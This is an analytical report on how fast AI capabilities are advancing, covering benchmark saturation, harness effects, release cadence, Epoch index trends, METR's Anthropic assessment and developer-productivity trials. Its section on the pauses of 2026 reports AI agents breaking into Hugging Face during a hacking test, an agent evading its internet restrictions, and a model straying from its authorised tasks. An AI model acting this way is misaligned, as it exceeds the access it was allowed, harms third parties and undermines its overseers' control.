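The formula also explains why money can shorten a lag in one part of a field but not in others. A university group whose budget hardly grows may wait decades to get the full benefit of a method that a large company can use in five years.

Measured algorithmic efficiency may rise steadily without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers, because mixture of experts gives the same twofold saving at every scale. The models are the same in both comparisons, so a researcher who used the LSTM as the baseline could report rapid algorithmic progress in years with no new inventions.

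Compute isn't the whole explanation, though. Epoch AI notes that models recently kept improving during a year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by compute. Better methods also let DeepSeek-V3 get strong results with less compute. Its final training run took about 2.8 million processor hours on less powerful chips, compared with 30.8 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Josephson argues that the most important of these methods work best at large scale, so they still favour developers with a lot of compute.

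A developer may also be able to spot a promising method without building the largest model. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI progress, argues that small experiments can show which methods will prove useful later. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than most outside researchers can get. Better forecasting from small tests would be a real improvement in how quickly people use ideas, but spending more on the tests would not. The milestone dates can't distinguish the two without data on how much compute each method needed and how much its users could afford, which neither Wissner-Gross's table nor its extension includes.

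## How quickly AI passes through the human range and exhausts tests

We can also time AI's progress on a task from when a machine first matches a human beginner to when it outperforms the best people. This avoids the question of when researchers invented an algorithm. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI develops, has collected several such histories. They are relevant to the claim that machines will get from the village idiot's level of intelligence to Einstein's very quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* casts doubt on this claim. Some people infer it from the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, that the two are almost side by side on the full scale of intelligence.

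In most of the tasks that AI Impacts examined, they took decades.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
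| ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

### Moving the two human levels

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes its starting date from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He gave a 1957 program an Elo rating of about 800, which is typical of a beginner, but named no source. Another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. The period ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, passing the highest human rating. AI Impacts chose that date because Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 didn't prove that the machine was the stronger player overall. AI took 40 to 56 years to cross the human range, depending on the dates used.

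The start date is even less certain for Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses that programs had passed beginners by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968, so crossing the human range took between 30 and 49 years. In draughts, the end date is debatable because the program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), they drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness.

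The evidence for StarCraft, a real-time war game, is weak at both the novice and the top end of the human range. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, relies on an impression from private talks with people who write StarCraft programs that a program could have beaten a novice as soon as the game came out in 1998. (He gives the duration as 21 years, but his dates are 20 years apart.) DeepMind's AlphaStar won its 2018 match at StarCraft II, a sequel from 2010. Its opponent ranked about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the win shows a high professional level rather than a superhuman one. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that AlphaStar later reached the top 0.15 percent of European players, still short of the very best. Many observers also complained that it controlled the game faster and more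 accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers this complaint mostly correct.

The three-year estimate for ImageNet depends on how accurately five people labelled photographs. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the researchers and a few friends did the labelling, and their accuracy ranged from 74 to 89 percent. AI Impacts dated the start of the crossing to 2012, when a machine first exceeded the group's median of 81 percent. Using the weakest of the five would move the start to about 2011, and using the strongest to 2013 or 2014, so the crossing could have taken one to four years.

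The upper level is the 5.1 percent error rate of one practised annotator. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that began from an AI Impacts prompt, instead counts 5.1 percent as *average* human performance and doesn't call a machine superhuman until 2017, when the error rate had halved. For limit hold 'em poker, it gives 18 years, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. The span would be 31 years if it started with a 1984 program that probably outplayed first-timers, or about ten if it ran from 1997 to Polaris, which was developed in 2007 and beat a team of professionals.

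AI can also take a long time to cross a narrow range of human performance. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs. The first program to detect it, in 1996, was already close to expert level. Johnson says in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that machines needed about ten more years to match the experts, but the dates she gives, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart.

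### Only skills that machines have mastered

The durations in the table are much shorter for tasks that machines took up later, but this may not show acceleration, because right truncation is again a problem. AI Impacts' prompt, as quoted in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, covers only skills "where machines have surpassed humans", which leaves out every unfinished crossing. AI Impacts published these histories in October 2020, so a crossing that began in 1957 could have lasted up to 63 years and still been included, while one that began in 2012 could have lasted no more than eight.

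The tasks are also unusual because four of the five are games, which have fixed rules, clear winners and, for chess and Go, enough prestige to attract rich sponsors. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* described robots as still below human level at handling objects, except in specific tasks. A list that included such skills would have some very long crossings that have not yet ended.

### The chart of ever-shorter test lifetimes

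A better-known argument for acceleration measures the time from a test's publication until machines reach human level on it. It usually comes with a chart showing that machines approached human level slowly at recognising handwritten digits and telephone speech, but reached it quickly on later language tests. The chart first appeared in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that people keep adding new questions to tests to expose models' weaknesses. Kiela and colleagues write that machines used to take decades to pass human performance on a benchmark and now routinely do it within a few years.

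Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update by Kiela and others, explains how they drew the lines. Each point is

(score − human score) / |starting score − human score|,

where the starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the test. Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 at human level, however far apart machines and people were at the start. Suppose people score 90 percent on two tests, and machines start at 20 percent on one and 80 percent on the other. Ten points of progress moves the first line to −0.86 and takes the second all the way to 0.

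Machines took about 14 years to match people on MNIST, the digit test, even though they started only about half a percentage point behind. The best program in the 1998 paper that introduced the test misread 0.7 percent of the digits, compared with an estimated 0.2 percent for people. A larger starting gap therefore doesn't explain why this early test took so long.

Reshmi Ghosh, on her website, gives lifetimes for a longer list of tests:

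| Test | Subject | Released | Years to human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1998 | 14 |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 2009 | 3 |
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 2016 | 2 |
| GLUE | Language tasks | 2018 | 1.2 |
| SuperGLUE | Harder language tasks | 2019 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 2020 | 4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 2021 | 2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 2023 | 1 |

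The ImageNet figure looks wrong. The images came out in 2009, and machines passed the practised annotator six years later, in 2015. The figures from 2016 onwards do not fall steadily, so the apparent trend comes mostly from comparing MNIST with the other tests.

Test conditions also changed. According to Contextual AI, progress looked slightly slower on the tests that followed SuperGLUE partly because researchers had begun to give models few or no worked examples. Previously, they had usually trained a model on thousands of examples of the task before testing it.

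A test also isn't necessarily exhausted when AI reaches human level on it. Ghosh gives GPQA one year, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says it lasted remarkably long and declares it saturated only in May 2026, two and a half years after its release. ImageNet systems passed human level in 2015 and kept improving for years. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* found that the best ImageNet score rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022.

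### How many tests are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation directly in 60 language tests. They used an index that rises towards 1 as the top models become harder to tell apart:

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference. For 29 of the 60 tests, the index was 0.7 or higher. These made up 43 percent of tests released within the previous two years and 55 percent of those more than five years old, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

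If 43 percent of such young tests are already saturated, test lifetimes must often be short. But we can't tell from the survey whether lifetimes are getting shorter, because it included only tests with up-to-date results. Old tests that saturated early have mostly dropped out of use, so the survey's figure for the share of old tests that are saturated is probably too low.

The count of 29 also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues adjust for test size. They treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, to stop very large tests from dominating. If the best model scores 90 percent on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85, the index is about 0.8 (high saturation) with the adjustment and 0.01 (low) without it. Removing the adjustment barely changes the ranking of the tests, but fewer than a fifth of them stay in the same category.

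### Four recent tests

The tests on the 2021 chart are now far too easy for frontier models, and designers have replaced them with much harder ones. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many academic fields, and FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out.

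| Test | Launched | Best score near launch | Later score | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Below 10% | 37.5% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | 10 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 10% | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 16 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 5 |

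The Humanity's Last Exam score is almost a year old, so it shows progress over the first ten months rather than the current record. The FrontierMath result comes from Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, and the score at launch from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out about three months after GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

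Models reached very high scores on ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 at around the same time, in the summer of 2026. That was 16 months after the launch of ARC-AGI-2 but only five months after the launch of ARC-AGI-3. The second interval is shorter simply because ARC-AGI-3 launched later, so the difference is not evidence that models are exhausting tests faster.

### The designer chooses the starting point

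A low starting score is often deliberate. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models score between 0.1 and 10 percent on a new test. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer, which guaranteed a low score at launch but did not ensure that the test would stay difficult for long.

Even if models improve at a constant rate, a test lasts longer when their starting score is lower. Suppose that a model's score follows the logistic curve used earlier for the spread of products, with the model's ability in place of time, and that ability rises by four units a year. Models will reach 99 percent after 2.9 years if they start at 0.1 percent, 2.3 years if they start at 1 percent, and 1.5 years if they start at 20 percent. Starting at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent adds about seven months, though few readers would notice that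 difference on a leaderboard.

How scores rise on a test also depends on its mix of questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that models exhaust the easy questions first, and those then stop providing information. Scores rise slowly and steadily on a test with a wide range of difficulty, but stay flat for a while and then jump on one whose questions are all about equally hard. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found both patterns in the records of older tests.

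ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule makes its jumps look larger. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model's score on each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs three times as many actions as that player gets 11 percent for the level, and one that needs the same number gets 100 percent. A model can therefore raise its score ninefold without solving a single extra level.

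### The same model on the same day

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information it can retain. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports both scores. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

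| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline comparison of 62.7 with 99.9 percent understates the effect because it uses the best score from each column. At the same "high" setting, the gap is 45 points. Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

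The harness had already changed the ranking of models in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense old material, which put it ahead of Opus 5. That is almost a fivefold rise, but OpenAI called its own post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general settings that every customer can use, but rejects harnesses written specifically for the benchmark. His concern is reasonable, because with a hand-made harness Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness's designers knew and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

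Letting a model keep its own reasoning is closer to how people use these systems, so 99.9 percent may be the better guide to what Astra can do. But measuring the speed of progress requires the same harness for both models. The rise over about six weeks is 70 points if Opus 5's official score is compared with Astra's adapter score, but 32 points if both models use the official harness.

### Practice, leaks and wrong answers

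Models can also improve on a test without improving much at the skill it is meant to measure. This happens most directly through contamination, when questions or answers from the test get into the training data. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests, whose secret questions should limit contamination, were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of their 60 tests were private, so this is weak evidence.

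Keeping test questions secret also doesn't stop developers from practising on similar ones. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, though nobody outside Anthropic knows what data the company used.

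*Dynabench* gives an older example of high scores failing to carry over to another test. Some models scored 90 percent or more on two popular tests of whether one sentence follows from another. These models couldn't get above 50 percent on later rounds of a test of the same task, in which people wrote examples to fool them.

Faulty questions usually have the opposite effect, because a model that answers correctly gets no credit. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, reject working solutions. A test like that can seem unsaturated long after models have mastered it. Errors can also raise the score of a model that learns to predict them. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that about 6 percent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, which is more than the practised annotator's total error rate.

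FrontierMath had serious errors too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update that corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems across the whole collection and left 43 problems in Tier 4. The launch score of about 5 percent was on the original 50, so it isn't strictly comparable with Astra's 97.6 percent. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems as the whole collection, a model that could solve all the sound ones would have scored about 58 percent at launch.

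### What a test of constant difficulty would need

Most of these objections don't apply to comparisons between successive models on the same version of a test, with the same harness and similar settings. The official ARC-AGI-3 scores are therefore good evidence that models got much better at unfamiliar games between March and September 2026, though practice may account for part of the gain. They aren't evidence that progress was faster than in 2020 or 2010, because nobody was running the same test then. The finding that AI took decades to cross the human range in chess and Go also holds up, since every reasonable pair of start and end dates gives decades, but those times can't be compared with a three-year crossing in a different task.

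A test that could compare AI progress in different periods would need new questions every year, written to the same rules and without checking which ones current models get wrong. The designers would need to keep the questions secret, have people verify the answers, and include a wide enough range of difficulty that models score neither near zero nor near the maximum. They would also need to run some of the same old models on each new edition. If a model from 2024 scores 30 percent on both the 2026 and 2027 editions, the difficulty probably hasn't changed, since neither set of questions can have been in the model's training data. Open-weight models are suitable because a company can't withdraw copies already downloaded. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a similar attempt, which links existing tests through models that have been run on several of them.

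Some human competitions meet part of this standard. Epoch AI suggests testing models where people already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official graders marked models' solutions. The organisers set new problems every year and choose them to challenge school pupils rather than to be hard for the latest models. But there are only six problems, so solving one more raises a model's score by about 17 percentage points, and a model that solves all six cannot score any higher.

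## How often laboratories release models and how much each adds

People who call AI development faster may mean that companies release models more often, that models gain more capability each year, or that a company takes less time to develop and release each model. Any one of these can change without the others. For example, a company that takes nine months to build each model can still release one every two months if it starts a new one every two months.

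### Release intervals, company by company

New leading models seem to arrive every couple of weeks because many companies are releasing them. If five companies each release a model every 60 days, a new one appears every 12 days on average. If a sixth company joins at the same pace, the average gap falls to 10 days, even though no company is releasing models more often than before.

Any count also needs a rule for which releases matter, because companies sell small, cheap versions alongside their best models. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) chose major versions by judgement. It counted 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, 8 from Google, 7 from Meta and 5 from DeepSeek between early 2023 and June 2026, and concluded that only Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases were speeding up. It states that Meta had released no frontier model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's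 Muse Spark in April 2026.

The table below uses Epoch's release dates and a stricter rule. A release counts only if it beat the company's previous best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and models launched within a day of each other count as one release. Each year ends on 13 August because the data stop on that day in 2026.

| Company | Releases, year to Aug 2024 | Releases, year to Aug 2025 | Releases, year to Aug 2026 | Points gained, year to Aug 2025 | Points gained, year to Aug 2026 |
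|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 5 | 5 | 21.0 | 11.7 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| Google | 2 | 5 | 3 | 18.7 | 11.3 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4.1 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3 | 5 | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| All five (points for the best model) | 10 | 18 | 22 | 20.0 | 12.5 |

In the latest year, the five companies together released a model every 17 days on average, compared with every 37 days two years earlier. The average gap between releases by the same company was about 83 days that year. Anthropic released models most often, averaging 61 days between releases, down from about six months two years earlier. DeepSeek's count also rose each year, but two of its five latest releases came in the final two weeks.

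OpenAI released models more often after 2024 and then held a steady pace. It released seven full-size closed models in each of the last two years, counting every named model whether or not it beat the last one. Google's count fell, though it may since have recovered. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, described Google as still accelerating its releases when Gemini 4 Neon came out with a small gain.

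The counts are small, and a company can raise its own by releasing two modest improvements separately instead of together. SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could each produce the same pattern. The count also doesn't measure how much models improved. The points columns show that OpenAI made five releases in each of the last two years but gained little more than half as many points in the second year as in the first.

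### The index behind the points

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more than 50 benchmarks. Models tested on several of them link the benchmarks together, so Epoch can place a new model tested only on recent, difficult ones on the same scale as GPT-4. The scale is arbitrary. According to the data website Globaia, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

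Epoch's fitted trend is 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, which implies that the rate of progress more than doubled. According to Aigazine, an earlier fit puts the change in April 2024, with 8.1 points a year before it and 15.3 after. Both fits use straight lines, so they are evidence that progress sped up once, around 2024, and then continued at a steady pace.

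Part of the change was a single jump when the first reasoning models came out. Their trend line started almost 5 points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate.

The older rate also depends on where the series begins. Epoch starts with GPT-4, which it considers the first true frontier model in its standard data. GPT-4 scored about 3 points above the line that Epoch later drew through it and its successors, and no model beat it for almost a year. Starting with an unusually good model makes early progress look slow, so the true speed-up may be smaller than the difference between the two slopes.

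Gains over a single year are even less reliable, because a release just before or after the cutoff can change them. The frontier gained 20.0 points in the year to 13 August 2025 and 12.5 in the next, which looks like a slowdown. But three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch scored at 167, and the twelve-month gain rose to 17 points. In November, Globaia put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, at least 20 points above the leader a year earlier.

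Epoch's trend line, fitted in September, gives a frontier score of about 168 by mid-November, with a 90 percent range that reaches 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore at the top of the range expected from steady progress. The comparison is rough, because Globaia's score for GPT-4 is 122 and Epoch's newest table has 126. One high score also can't show whether the trend has become steeper.

### Shorter leads and smaller steps

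GPT-4 topped the index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. Almost all of this acceleration happened at once, when GPT-4 lost the lead. Epoch's newest table shows 16 completed leads between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median was 48 days for both the first eight and the last eight.

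A new leading model doesn't always come from a different company, either. In the same table, 17 models took the lead after GPT-4, but the lead passed to a different company only nine times. The other eight times, a company beat its own model.

Comparing how often records fall with how much each one adds gives this picture:

| Period | New records | Days per record | Mean points per record | Median points per record | Points per year |
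|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | 6 | 107 | 2.75 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| o1 to Claude Fable 5 (December 2024 to June 2026) | 11 | 49 | 1.80 | 2.0 | 13.4 |

After o1, records came 2.2 times as often, but each added a third less on average, so yearly progress rose by a factor of 1.4. Counting only the records would overstate the acceleration.

The averages are also misleading, because two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, accounted for 12.7 of the 16.5 points gained between GPT-4 and o1. The other four records added less than a point each on average. The median gain per record rose after o1, even though the mean fell. GPT-4's long lead distorts the frequencies in the same way. Without that lead, records came every 58 days before o1 and every 49 days after.

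If GPT-6 Astra set the next record after Fable 5, including it raises the later mean from 1.8 points to about 2.0. But Epoch re-estimates the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, and the changes can be as large as a typical step. GPT-5.5 Pro has 159.4 points in one Epoch edition, 161.3 in another and 161.7 in the newest. In the second of these editions, Claude Fable 5 has 161.0 points and sets no record.

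OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each improved in larger steps than the frontier did. In the year to August 2026, the average record raised the frontier by 1.8 points, while the average release raised OpenAI's own best score by 2.3 points, Anthropic's by 3.0 and Google's by 3.8. Part of each company's gain only brought it level with competitors that had overtaken it. Short leads and small records are to be expected when several companies are close together, even if none of them is improving faster than before.

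### A second speed-up inside Anthropic

The best evidence of a further acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and saw scores for the company's unreleased models. According to Globaia, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the Epoch index before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

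Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have been behind in 2025 and then caught up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

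Epoch's public table gives some support to the first explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind the frontier in September 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was in the lead by June 2026. Anthropic's best public score rose by 22 points a year between those two models, 1.7 times the 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet 4.5. But Fable 5 was still Anthropic's best model when the table ended nine weeks later. Including those nine weeks lowers the ratio to 1.4, and the true ratio is probably between 1.4 and 1.7.

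Unreleased models account for some of METR's result. Thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It adds that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Anthropic's Mythos. If an analyst dates unreleased models from the end of training but older ones from their release, the newest scores also appear too early. Moving the last point of a twelve-month series two months earlier would make the slope a fifth steeper.

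According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks AI tools account for most of it. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A recent speed-up at Anthropic seems likely, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it was twofold or that it happened elsewhere.

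### Time horizons, and where the ruler ends

METR also measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the model can run. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November.

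A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50 percent reliability and 70 minutes for 80 percent. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent is therefore far from reliably doing a day's work.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so people usually quote its doubling time. Growth is already very fast when the doubling time is constant, and progress on this measure has accelerated only if the doubling time has shortened. METR's January estimates were 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17.

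That is evidence of a faster trend since 2024, but the shortest figure comes from the fewest models. In March, METR also found an error that had raised some recent horizons by up to a quarter. Correcting it removes up to six weeks of progress at the rate since 2023. Globaia gives 129 days for the period since 2023, close to METR's earlier figure.

By April 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A test with few very long tasks can't distinguish a model that handles 20-hour tasks from one that handles 40-hour tasks, so it can't confirm or contradict the speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic in the autumn. If horizons appear to level off after April, this may be only because the tasks are too short.

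### From training to release

The leading companies announce their releases but rarely publish when training starts and finishes. Developers of open-weight models disclose more. Meta trained OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, in 33 days, and the largest LLaMA took about 21 days. Dividing total chip hours by the number of chips gives about 57 days for DeepSeek-V3, which used 2,048 chips, and at least 80 days for the largest Llama 3.1, which used up to 16,000.

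These final training runs got longer between 2022 and 2024 while releases became more frequent. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the length of a run depends partly on budget, since a company with twice as many chips can finish the same work in about half the time. The figures also leave out months of preparation and failed experiments. But they show that frequent releases don't require short training runs.

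Outsiders can roughly estimate how long a closed model took to finish and release from its knowledge cutoff, the date of the newest information in its training data. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and Anthropic released it on 24 July. Anthropic therefore completed the last part of the model's training, the safety tests and the launch in 12 weeks or less.

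Anthropic's documentation gives a training-data cutoff of April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released that June, so the limit was about the same two years earlier. The interval between cutoff and release was six to seven months for Claude 3 Opus. This suggests that Anthropic shortened the last stage before release in early 2024 and may not have shortened it since. This evidence is weak because a developer can add recent text late in training, and the cutoff doesn't show when the work began.

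Safety testing has sometimes become much shorter. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 says the model finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week, while GPT-4's testers had six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Even if they did, shorter testing brings a release forward without the model being built any faster.

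Other models wait much longer for release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. When METR published its assessment on 5 November, the July model had already waited more than three months, longer than Opus 5 can have waited. METR also found a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released. A study of released models alone would miss these waits and make the time from training to release look too short, which is another case of right truncation.

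### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 some companies deliberately lengthened the release cycle. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

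The Press Trust of India reported in September that an agent in training had got round its internet restrictions, and that OpenAI had paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

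The effect on release intervals is hard to see. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 133 days after GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's previous best on the Epoch index. That was OpenAI's longest gap between its own record scores since April 2024, but a two-week pause explains only a small part of it. The shelved model has no release date, so it doesn't lengthen any average.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its work on 12 September, while METR was still doing its assessment. Anthropic shows no clear sign of having slowed down since. One of its unreleased models finished training around that date or in the following weeks, and Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on the index in November.

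## Whether AI tools shorten the work of AI research

Much of METR's best evidence that AI tools sped up Anthropic's progress is secret. Public evidence is mostly about programming, which is a large part of AI research but far from all of it. The most reliable public evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who may use AI, or on which tasks.

### What the trials found

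Early trials found large time savings. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers wrote a basic web server as fast as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, were 56 percent faster than those without it. But few programmers work mostly on small, self-contained tasks, and the model's training data probably included many similar servers.

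In a trial by METR, 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

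The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. But the times they recorded for each task showed that work taking 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, the programmers already knew them well, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows programmers down in other settings, or that later models would slow them down in this one.

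METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

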